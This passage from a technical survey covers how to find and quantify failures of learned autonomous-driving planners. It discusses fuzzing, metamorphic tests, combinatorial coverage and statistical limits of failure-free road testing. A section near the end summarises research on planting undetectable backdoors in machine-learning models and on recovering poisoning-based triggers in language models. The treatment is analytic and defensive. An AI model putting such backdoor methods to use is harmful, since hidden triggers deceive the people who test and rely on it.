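Experts often start by combining a function, such as "brake for an obstacle", with guide words like "no", "late" or "unneeded" to get possible deviations, then ask what could cause each one. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event. Needless braking might branch into "perception detects a false obstacle" and "the planner brakes although perception detected no obstacle", and each branch continues until the analysts reach causes they can assess.

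These methods find a deviation such as "braking when unneeded" more easily than its cause, because the deviation follows directly from the guide words. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analysed the emergency brake of a robot vehicle with four lidar sensors. They divided the function into sensing, interpretation of the sensor data, decision and actuation. They took candidate conditions from a database that follows a list in ISO 21448, in which weather branches into rain, snow and fog, and each of these into light, medium and heavy. Starting with a dry road in clear weather, they added one condition at a time and considered which part of the function it would affect.

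The published extract of their results lists heavy snow, which can shorten the lidar's range; heavy fog, which can look like an obstacle; and heavy rain, which makes the road slippery. At 50 km/h, their safe-distance formula gives about 40 metres if the car can brake at 5 m/s², but 57 metres if a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s².

The analysts could find all three conditions because each makes some part of the task physically harder. A signal cabinet beside the road does not make sensing, interpretation, decision or braking harder. It matters only because of a pattern in the training data, which does not appear when analysts divide the function into these parts. They could add cabinets to the database, but they would have no reason to choose them over thousands of other roadside objects. Sequences of events are also easy to miss, because a condition like "heavy snow" describes only a state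 of the world.

Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, criticises two assumptions behind the traditional methods. Failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, considers one failure at a time, and fault trees treat their basic events as independent. In the earlier flower-bed example, 22% of frames contained a flower bed and 80% showed an open road. If the two were independent, 17.6% of frames would show both, but only 4% did.

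### Letting failures choose the scenes

Adee, Gansch and colleagues write in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) that ISO 21448 lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for discovering new triggers. Their method combines expert knowledge with recorded failures. Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows connect scene factors to a failure, and its probabilities come from the data. A statistical test then selects scenes for closer inspection. The experts look for possible triggers in those scenes, add them to the network and repeat the test.

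In a simplified example of such a test, the network predicts that a detector will miss 2% of nearby, fully visible cars in dry weather. In one group of scenes, the detector misses 8 out of 100 such cars. If the prediction were right, 8 or more misses would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the scenes probably share a factor that the network doesn't include.

Adee applied the method to a lidar-based vehicle detector. The initial network included occlusion, reflections, weather and truncation, where part of a vehicle lies outside the sensor's view. The selected scenes included cars loaded on a trailer, and some contained labeling errors, which are faults in the test data, not the detector. Adee added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition.

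This approach could also discover an irrelevant feature, because nobody has to explain a failure in advance. Somebody might notice if most of the selected scenes contained a grey cabinet, but traffic density is a much easier pattern to recognise, since dense traffic plausibly makes cars harder to detect.

The method also needs recorded failures. In the city where the planner learned to brake for cabinets, its braking is usually correct, so the data contain few failures to investigate. Even in another city, someone has to decide which braking was needless, whereas a car that a detector missed can be identified directly from the labels. Adee lists rare events and the supply of labelled data among the method's limitations.

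### Fuzzing with roadside objects

Simulation can produce failures that no recording contains. In fuzzing, a program repeatedly changes the input to a system and checks for misbehaviour. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, which changes only ordinary roadside objects, such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants. This makes it unusually relevant to finding failures triggered by features that should not affect driving.

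Twelve placement rules keep the scenes realistic. For example, trees must stand at least 3 metres from lamp posts, and bins must not block the road. Most of the rules came from Singapore's public guidelines and the rest from waste companies. Only 1.6% of random layouts with seven objects satisfied all the rules, so TrashFuzz builds the rules into its search.

The search needs a measure of how close a drive came to breaking a traffic law, called robustness and written $\rho$. If the law requires a speed below 100 km/h and the car reaches at most 90, the robustness is 10. A value of zero or less means that the car broke the law. The algorithm works as follows:

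1. Split the traffic law into smaller conditions, so that violating any one of them violates the law.
2. Place $n$ objects at random. Describe each by its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the right, its rotation and its type.
3. Simulate a drive through this layout.
4. Change each object in turn, within the placement rules, and simulate a drive through each of the $n$ new layouts.
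5. Calculate the robustness of each new drive for every condition not yet violated. If it is zero or less, save the layout and cross off the condition.
6. Otherwise, calculate the effect of the change,

$$G = \frac{\rho(\varphi,\pi)-\rho(\varphi,\pi')}{E(\lambda)-E(\lambda')},$$

   where $\varphi$ is the condition, $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ are the old and new layouts, $E$ turns a layout into numbers, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two drives. Remember the change with the largest absolute effect.
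7. Use that change to create the next layout and return to step 3. Stop when the car has violated every condition or the search reaches its limit.

Sun and colleagues ran TrashFuzz on Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and caused it to violate 15 of the 24 traffic laws they could test. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed. In one case, an ordinary-looking arrangement of bins led Apollo to mistake a red light for green.

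The bins are clearly an irrelevant trigger, but not necessarily evidence of a spurious correlation. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to an overloaded perception system, which could happen even if the training data contained no link between bins and green lights. An engineer would need follow-up experiments, such as the object-by-object audits described earlier, to find out what the system relied on. Gerstenecker and colleagues observe that most methods for inducing failures do not investigate how the failures arose.

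TrashFuzz also needs changes that bring the car measurably closer to a violation. If a planner swerves only when three cones stand together, moving one cone at a time may have no effect until the third is in place, so the search can find that arrangement only by chance.

### Other guided searches

DriveFuzz, by Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, changes the traffic, the weather and slippery patches on the road. When a drive ends without a violation, DriveFuzz counts signs of poor driving and calculates

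$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right).$$

DriveFuzz counts instances of hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turns, oversteer and understeer. The smallest distance to another road user is $d_{\min}$, and $c$ sets its weight. DriveFuzz keeps the scenario with the lowest score, adds another road user or slippery patch, and continues the search.

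It found 34 bugs, three of them in the simulator. Of the 33 that were new, 24 were errors of program logic. One driving system, for example, treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green. This is a good yield, but much of the tested software was handwritten, so it is weak evidence of how many spurious correlations the method would find in an end-to-end planner.

The planner that brakes for cabinets at 5 m/s² would also avoid a lower score for hard braking, because DriveFuzz counts braking as hard only from about 5.9 m/s². A vehicle close behind could still lower the score through $d_{\min}$. But the simulator's map fixes the positions of buildings and other static objects, so DriveFuzz cannot move a cabinet away from its junction.

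In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) search for failures around near misses. Their tool, Foresee, predicts where the car could soon be, identifies moments when the car nearly failed, and varies the scene around those moments. It exposed 2.3 times as many failures as random search across end-to-end and modular systems. Near misses help guide the search when danger increases gradually, but a planner that ignores a cabinet until the car is close to it may fail without warning.

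Adaptive stress testing searches for whole sequences of events that lead to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find the most likely sequence. For a car, the program might choose a pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural-network version found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by an earlier tree search.

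Adaptive stress testing suits failures that depend on history because it can build up a misleading history step by step. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system but not in another. An engineer could use it to compare a planner with a copy whose memory is empty. However, Corso, Du and colleagues found that the original method tends to return unavoidable accidents and repeat the same types of failure (*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, 2019). They got more varied failures by building knowledge about driving into the search, so the search again relies on what experts know.

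Hodge and colleagues instead have a language model write the scenarios from the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment. Another language model criticises each scenario, and the simulation results determine whether the next one should be similar or new. This can produce far more ideas than a meeting of experts, but the model works from much the same documents as the experts, and those would not mention that the planner brakes for cabinets.

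In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) present a way to identify which component caused a failure found by a search. They replace a component's output with the ideal output, which the simulator can supply, and repeat the drive to see whether the failure disappears. This identified the right component in every test with a real bug. It would not reveal which object in the scene misled that component, and it would not work on an end-to-end planner, which has no separate components to replace.

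### Tests that need no correct answer

A metamorphic test compares two outputs of the same system without requiring a correct answer for either. The tester changes the input and states how the output should respond. If the change is irrelevant, the output should stay the same within a margin $\epsilon$:

$$|f(x')-f(x)| \le \epsilon.$$

Metamorphic testing suits planners because nobody has to specify the ideal path. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies it to generated road images. When the generator partly hides the lane or narrows it without changing its direction, the output must stay within a margin of the original output. An engineer could similarly add a cabinet to a picture of an open road to test whether it changes the planner's output.

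The difficulty is deciding which changes are irrelevant. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a rule that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds more road users. If one of them is a cyclist in the car's escape path, a good planner should break this rule.

The edited scene must also look real enough that the planner does not react to flaws in the editing. For *AutoMT* (2025), people rated 118 generated test cases, and 64.5% scored above neutral for consistency. Some looked blurred or showed objects moving in ways that did not fit the earlier frames. A planner that remembers earlier frames might fail such a test because of the impossible movement rather than the feature under test.

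### Red lights in daylight

Engineers can also write difficult scenarios by hand. Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) created 100 in CARLA for *Safe2Drive*: 75 with work zones, 10 with pedestrians who step into the road, and 15 with hidden pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. They tested two end-to-end planners, LEAD and SimLingo, in towns from the training data. LEAD's driving score was 39.95, compared with 94.70 on Bench2Drive, and SimLingo's was 41.00, compared with 85.07.

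The weather results are the most relevant to unknown triggers. The table shows the number of routes on which each planner ran a red light or hit a fixed object.

| Conditions | Routes | LEAD, red light | SimLingo, red light | LEAD, fixed object | SimLingo, fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 34 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Foggy dusk | 33 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Stormy night | 33 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

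Seven of the nine red-light violations happened on clear days, so tests concentrated on fog and storms would probably have missed most of them. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the planners do not reliably determine when a visible signal requires a stop.

But the numbers are small. If the weather made no difference, all three of LEAD's violations would fall on clear-day routes about 4% of the time, and at least four of SimLingo's six about 10% of the time. The two results are also not independent, since both planners drove the same routes. Each route counts under only one kind of weather, so the clear-day routes may have had more difficult signals. Driving every route in all three conditions would separate the effect of the weather from that of the route.

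Bad weather seemed to matter for SimLingo, which has only cameras and hit fixed objects much more often on stormy nights. LEAD, which also has lidar and radar, showed no such increase. A search for triggers therefore needs to cover ordinary conditions as well as difficult ones, and the right balance between them may depend on the planner.

### Changing only the past

An engineer can test whether a planner $f(x,s)$ depends on history by keeping the current input $x$ fixed and changing the stored state $s$. For example, the engineer could save one state after steady driving, $s_A$, and another after slowing for a cyclist who has since turned off the road, $s_B$. Loading each state with the same view of an empty road would show whether $f(x,s_A)$ and $f(x,s_B)$ differ. The simulation should then continue from both states, because a difference in output may disappear within a second or grow.

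A simpler test is to reset the memory and compare $f(x,s_A)$ with $f(x,s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the state just after the system starts. The outputs may differ for good reason, since a planner should remember a pedestrian who has walked behind a van. A difference shows a harmful dependence only if nothing in the past should still affect the output.

Some effects may take minutes to build up. To find them, the engineer can run the same short clip after a long drive and after a fresh start. DriveFuzz restarts the driving system for each scenario, so it doesn't test the effects of earlier driving.

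Of the studies described so far, the one by Chuang and colleagues came closest to changing only the history. It replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, which tests a single artificial history in which nothing moved. The ExceptionDrive benchmark kept the history fixed, and the CADET audit cleared it at every frame.

Luo and colleagues let AR-WAM's memory persist through complete recordings. But the planner uses only five camera frames, spanning two seconds, for each decision, although its stored features can carry traces of earlier frames. They compared it with a version retrained without visual history, not with the same network after a memory reset. The version with history produced more consistent consecutive plans, scoring 88.0 compared with 84.8. This could be because history helps the planner track movement, or because it makes the planner more likely to keep an old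 plan.

*Not All History Helps* (2026) tests a planner with one, two or four previous planning cycles in memory. It finds that a longer history does not guarantee better plans, and it warns about outdated information. The comparison is evidence about how much memory to keep, but it does not identify which past events mislead the planner.

*DeepCruiser* (2018) measures how thoroughly a test explores the memory of a recurrent network. It groups similar stored states and records how the network moves between the groups, so the tester can see which groups and transitions the test sequences have reached. Reaching a state does not show that the resulting plan was safe, so the output needs a separate check.

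None of these studies loads two realistic pasts into the same planner, gives it the same current scene, and then lets it drive on.

Ignoring what happened earlier can also distort an estimate of how rare a failure is. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of images and causes a crash after 20 consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is $0.01^{20}=10^{-40}$. But if each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is $0.01\times0.9^{19}$, or about 1 in 740.

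In their own model of a camera-based detector, the chance of missing an obstacle depends on 14 numbers describing its type, position, rotation and visibility, but not on earlier misses. They made misses artificially common and corrected for this afterwards, which let them study crashes that had not occurred in 10,000 ordinary simulations. However, they acknowledge that other factors, such as reflections and the time of day, probably affect the detector too. The model also leaves out false detections, so it could not reproduce phantom braking.

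### Covering combinations

Suppose a tester describes each moment of a drive by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a cabinet, a junction or a vehicle close behind. One moment has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations, which a simulator could easily test. Five moments in a row have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations. If each took one second to simulate, 10,000 simulators would need more than 3,500 years to test them all.

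The goal of combinatorial testing is therefore to include every small combination of values at least once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines $t$-way coverage as the share of valid combinations of $t$ values that appear in a set of tests. In this example, nine well-chosen sequences can include every pair of values, and a hundred random sequences would probably include every triple.

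If a planner brakes whenever there is a cabinet but no junction, testing every pair of values will include the trigger. Testing every triple will include it if the planner must also have slowed two steps earlier. The Cruise bus collision required at least three events in the right order. A hundred random sequences would have only about a 9% chance of including a trigger that needs ten particular values.

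*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs can reveal more than 90% of software failures. It recommends adding random tests because larger combinations can still cause faults. The 90% figure may not apply to a neural network, which can combine thousands of pixels in a single decision.

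*ComOpT* (2021) used the method on Apollo and found situations in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) mentions another study that covered every triple of parameters in lane changes.

Coverage also depends on how the tester divides up continuous quantities. PlanT 2.0 accelerated into a stationary car when the gap was less than 6 metres. If a tester treats all gaps from 0 to 10 metres as one value, a single test at 8 metres covers that value and misses the fault. The length of each time step matters in the same way for histories. Above all, coverage counts only the features on the tester's list, so a campaign can reach 100% without testing the planner on an unlisted object, such as a cabinet.

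### What the simulator contains

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on finding dangerous scenarios and concluded that coverage remained an open problem. Their review describes scenarios through factors that a tester can set, such as the angle of the sun or the friction of the road. A search can vary only factors that the simulator includes. If the simulator has no signal cabinets, for example, no search will reveal that the planner brakes for them.

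Developers can add more objects, as Sun and colleagues did from a public collection of 3D models. But someone still has to choose them, and a simulated cabinet may lack the detail that the planner responds to, such as a particular reflection or a sticker on its door. A simulator can also cause failures. DriveFuzz found three simulator bugs, which included steering commands that CARLA applied incorrectly and results that changed between runs.

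Learned simulators generate scenes from patterns in recorded driving, so the scenes can include objects that nobody deliberately added. *WM-Cov* (2026) measures coverage for tests in such simulators and records whether each generated outcome is valid enough to count as evidence. However, a simulator trained on the same recordings as the planner may learn the same correlation. It would then tend to put cabinets at junctions and seldom on open roads, where the planner's mistake would become visible.

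## What failure-free testing can and cannot prove

A search that finds no trigger does not show how likely one is on the road, because the scenes were selected for the search. But if a vehicle is driven at random and meets situations as often in testing as it will in use, a long test without failure sets an upper limit on the failure rate, even if nobody knows what the triggers are. The limit depends on what counts as a separate trial.

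### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vehicle then passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that would still let it pass 5% of the time, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 3,000 trials without failure, the failure probability is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

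The 95% is the minimum probability that 3,000 trials would produce at least one failure if the vehicle's failure probability were 1 in 1,000 or higher. It is not the probability that the vehicle is within that limit, which also depends on what there was reason to believe before the test. A vehicle that fails on average once in 10,000 trials would pass the same test 74% of the time.

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to distance, treating each mile as a trial. The US fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is no worse takes $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. Their other figures allow for failures during the test.

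| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate of the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

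The last row gives the distance at which a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 would take five months. But a company normally has that many driverless cars on the road only after releasing them, and the test was meant to help decide whether to do so.

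The test also has to detect failures. A needless stop for a cabinet with nobody behind it leaves no damage and may be logged as a success. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* points out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

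### How many trials there are in an hour

Trials are independent if, for a given failure probability, the result of one gives no information about the next. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assume this for each mile driven but concede that it may not hold. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider the assumption reasonable when the software rarely has to act and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between actions. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system comes close to meeting these conditions. A planner with memory violates them because it acts many times a second, each image resembles the last, and its stored state carries over.

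An hour of driving at 10 frames a second gives 36,000 frames. If each frame were an independent trial, an hour without failure would limit the failure probability to $3/36{,}000$, or 1 in 12,000 per frame. But if the conditions and the stored state typically persist for 20 seconds, a planner that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next 200 correctly as well. The hour then contains only about 180 separate trials, and the limit is $3/180$, or 1 in 60 per 20-second segment.

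The model that Salako and Zhao use leads to the same number. It has two parameters, the failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of $n$ trials without failure is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For small $x$ and large $n$, this is close to $e^{-n(1-\lambda)x}$, so $n$ dependent trials give about as much evidence as $n(1-\lambda)$ independent ones. If failures last 200 frames on average, $\lambda$ is 0.995, and 36,000 frames count as about 180 independent trials. If $\lambda=1$, the formula reduces to $1-x$ however long the test lasts, so the whole test counts as a single trial.

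Both limits allow about three failures an hour, but the per-frame calculation allows three isolated wrong frames, while the other allows three 20-second spells of error. This matters because harm usually comes from errors that last. As with the detector that missed an obstacle in 20 consecutive images, treating the frames as independent would make a long spell seem practically impossible, but this test only limits its probability to about 1 in 60 per segment.

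Engineers would have to justify the 20-second assumption for their own planner. If conditions persist for two minutes, the hour contains 30 trials and the limit is about 1 in 10. Restarting the planner before each randomly chosen short clip would produce more independent trials, but the result would apply only to a planner that has just started.

Counting by the mile avoids some of this difficulty, because a mile at 25 mph takes 144 seconds, but it does not help with conditions that last longer. A thousand laps of one test route in one dry month cover many miles but few streets. If no cabinet stands on an open stretch of that route, the planner's dependence on cabinets will not show up on any lap.

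### Many rare triggers

Testing also finds failures, which developers then repair. How much the repairs help depends on how many different triggers cause the failures.

Suppose that a planner has 1,000 triggers and a vehicle meets each of them once per 100 million km on average. Together they cause one failure per 100,000 km. In a test of 10 million km, the vehicle meets each trigger 0.1 times on average, so the probability of meeting a particular one at least once is

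$$1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The test therefore produces about 100 failures and finds about 95 triggers. If the developers repair all of these perfectly, 905 remain, and the vehicle fails once per 110,000 km. Ten million kilometres of testing have thus reduced the failure rate by less than a tenth. Testing for 100 million km would find 632 triggers, and repairing them would leave one failure per 270,000 km. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth of its original value would take 230 million km.

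Now suppose that the planner has only ten triggers, each of which the vehicle meets once per million km. The initial failure rate is the same. But in a test of 10 million km, the vehicle meets each trigger about ten times. The test almost certainly reveals them all, so the repairs remove the whole problem.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) makes this argument with larger numbers. In both of his examples, a vehicle has one unsafe surprise per million miles and the company tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the vehicle encounters each about ten times. If there are 100,000, it encounters 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises only to 1.01 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing (2018)* concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe if most surprises are individually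 very rare. The vehicle would also have to recognize new situations and stay safe in them.

Whether the distribution of triggering conditions is heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of edge cases, but it suits some triggers better than others. A vehicle facing a collapsed bridge might recognise that it needs help, but one that brakes for a grey cabinet probably would not, because a street with a cabinet on it does not look unusual.

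### Estimating what the test has missed

The failures in a test contain some evidence about the triggers that it did not find. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

$$P(\text{next failure has a new trigger}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of failures and $N_1$ is the number of triggers that caused exactly one of them.

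With 1,000 rare triggers, the 100 failures would come from about 90 triggers that occurred once and 5 that occurred twice. The estimate is $90/100$, or 90%. Because all the triggers are equally common, the true value is the share of them that the test did not encounter, which is $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%. With ten common triggers, the test would also produce about 100 failures, but each trigger would have caused about ten of them, so $N_1$ and the estimate would both be zero. A developer can therefore distinguish the two situations from the failure log, although the failure rates are identical.

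The formula works for any mixture of common and rare triggers. Suppose a trigger occurs $\mu$ times on average in a test. The probability that it occurs exactly once is $\mu e^{-\mu}$. The probability that it does not occur is $e^{-\mu}$, and a missed trigger would cause $\mu$ failures on average in a second test of the same length, so the expected number of failures from missing it is also $\mu e^{-\mu}$. The number of triggers seen exactly once therefore estimates how many failures the unseen triggers would cause in another such test.

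For a learned driving function, it may be hard to decide which failures share a trigger. If the planner brakes once for a telephone cabinet and once for a grey dustbin, an engineer could count one trigger (grey boxes) or two. Treating every failure as unique makes the estimate 100%, and grouping too many failures together makes it too low. The developers must also not change the software during the test. If they repair each trigger as soon as it appears, none can appear twice, and even the ten common triggers would look rare. If the test produces no failures, the estimate cannot be calculated, and only the rule of three can be used.

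### New software and new roads

The calculation of 905 remaining triggers assumed that repairs create no new ones. This is optimistic for a learned function, since retraining can change its weaknesses even if only the random seed differs. The rule of three has the same problem, because it assumes a single failure probability for all $n$ trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* therefore requires the tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

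This requirement is hard to meet. The fleet of 3,000 cars drives 55 million miles a month. If the company updates the software monthly, each version accumulates at most 55 million miles, and a month without a death supports an upper limit of 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate.

Changing the roads changes the failure probability too, even if the software stays the same. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide driving into categories and estimate the failure probability as

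$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{1}{2+t_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of driving in category $i$ and $t_i$ is the number of tests passed in it. The fraction $1/(2+t)$ is the average failure probability after $t$ successes if every value was equally plausible beforehand, so it is a best guess and not an upper limit like $3/n$.

Suppose that a company has passed 998 tests on dry roads and 8 on wet ones. In a city where 10% of driving is on wet roads, the estimated failure rate is $0.9/1{,}000 + 0.1/10$, or about 1.1%. In a city where half of driving is on wet roads, it is 5.05%. The estimate is higher because the second city has more wet-road driving, which the company has hardly tested, even though no test has failed and the software is the same. Haensel and colleagues use such changes to decide where to add tests. The method can adjust only for categories on its list. If the second city has the same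 weather as the first but has its cabinets in different places, the estimate stays the same while the true failure rate rises.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test of the network itself can make all this driving unnecessary for every network. The proof uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants on purpose. Whoever planted it can use a secret key to alter any input slightly so that the network gives a chosen output.

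They proved two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that someone without the key, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Second, for two particular training methods that use random features, a trainer can add a backdoor that even someone with the complete network and its training data cannot efficiently detect. In this case, the trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

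A company that buys a trained network from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rely on testing alone to rule out a planted trigger. Both constructions need a trainer who deliberately hides a trigger, so the proof is not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable ones.

Random driving is itself an efficient test in the cryptographic sense. If ordinary traffic produced the triggering inputs with any appreciable frequency, a tester could find one by driving around and comparing the altered network with the original. The backdoored inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in normal data, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. Such a trigger is dangerous in an attack, but a vehicle is extremely unlikely to meet it by accident. The accidental triggers that matter for safety are more common than this but still rare enough to escape most testing. Most affordable road tests would miss a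 trigger that occurs once per 100 million km, even though it is far too common to count as hidden in the cryptographic sense.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for triggers that enter a network only through the labels of its training data. If training can install such a trigger from a set of labelled examples, anyone with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule for what activates it. In experiments on four language models, every effective trigger could be recovered.

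A dependence on cabinets also comes from the data and involves no secret key, so it resembles Kaneko's case more than that of Goldwasser and colleagues. The theorem does not strictly cover it, because it assumes that the examples in training and in later use come from the same source, and the cabinet causes trouble when the sources differ. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. An engineer with a few hundred recordings of needless braking beside cabinets could probably work out the pattern, but it is difficult to get those recordings before anyone suspects cabinets.

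### Starting from prior knowledge

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything the developers knew before the test, which Zhao and colleagues argue can make it too pessimistic. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results. Few people could justify a complete set of such probabilities, so the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a lower limit on the failure rate based on what is technically possible. The method then finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits these statements.

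In their example, the claim is a fatality rate no higher than the human rate, $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ per mile, and the goal $\epsilon$ is a hundred times lower. In the least favourable case, the true rate is either exactly $\epsilon$ or only just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\epsilon)n} = 19.$$

With $\theta=0.9$, the odds before the test are 9 to 1, and 69 million miles are enough. With $\theta=0.1$, 476 million miles are needed, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

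The reduction in required miles also disappears if people die during the test. For a fatality rate 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles, with about 43 expected deaths. With 43 deaths and $\theta=0.9$, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles.

The argument therefore depends on whether 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods and, for example, brings the vehicle to a safe stop when the learned part makes a mistake. This is a reasonable defence against a planner that fails to brake, but a much weaker one against a planner that brakes for cabinets, because the subsystem's response is also to stop. To prevent needless braking, it would have to monitor the traffic behind and sometimes override the planner's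 braking, which would make it harder to verify.

The same approach can carry evidence over to a new version or city. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the assessor has only an 80% belief that the new version is at least as good as the old one, and no separate confidence that it meets the engineering goal. Even 80% may be hard to defend for a retrained planner.

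Dependent trials remain a problem even with prior knowledge. Salako and Zhao show that assuming independence can make Bayesian estimates extremely optimistic, because software that fails in clusters may well pass a long test despite a high failure rate. Their method lets assessors state how much they doubt that trials are independent, then calculates the least favourable result.

### Testing the parts separately

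Another way to reduce the test distance is to measure how often a dangerous situation arises and how often a component fails in it, then multiply the two. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that has to stop for stationary obstacles on a straight road. If the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and its perception system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

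The perception system has several chances to detect each obstacle, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not adjust the 1 in 1,000 figure to account for them. They assume the worst case, in which all the estimates fail together, because successive sensor frames are not independent.

Even so, this method requires far less driving. To show less than one collision per million km with 90% confidence, it needs about 16,000 perception samples and obstacle counts from 26,500 km of road, provided that the true obstacle and error rates are half the permitted ones. Testing the whole car would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision. The perception samples and obstacle counts can also come from different sources, and the counts remain valid if the perception system changes.

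Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, build a more detailed model, in which the car moves between fast and slow driving, intersections and open road, and situations that do or do not require braking. They took the frequencies of these changes from recordings of human drivers. With perfect planning and a perception system that overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. They could not measure some other rates, so they tried a range of values to see which rates mattered most.

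In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate a learned classifier's reliability by testing it on small variations of known inputs and weighting the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. They intend the estimate partly to supply the prior knowledge that Zhao and colleagues need. But adding a cabinet to an image of an open road is not a small variation, so such a test could easily miss a dependence on cabinets.

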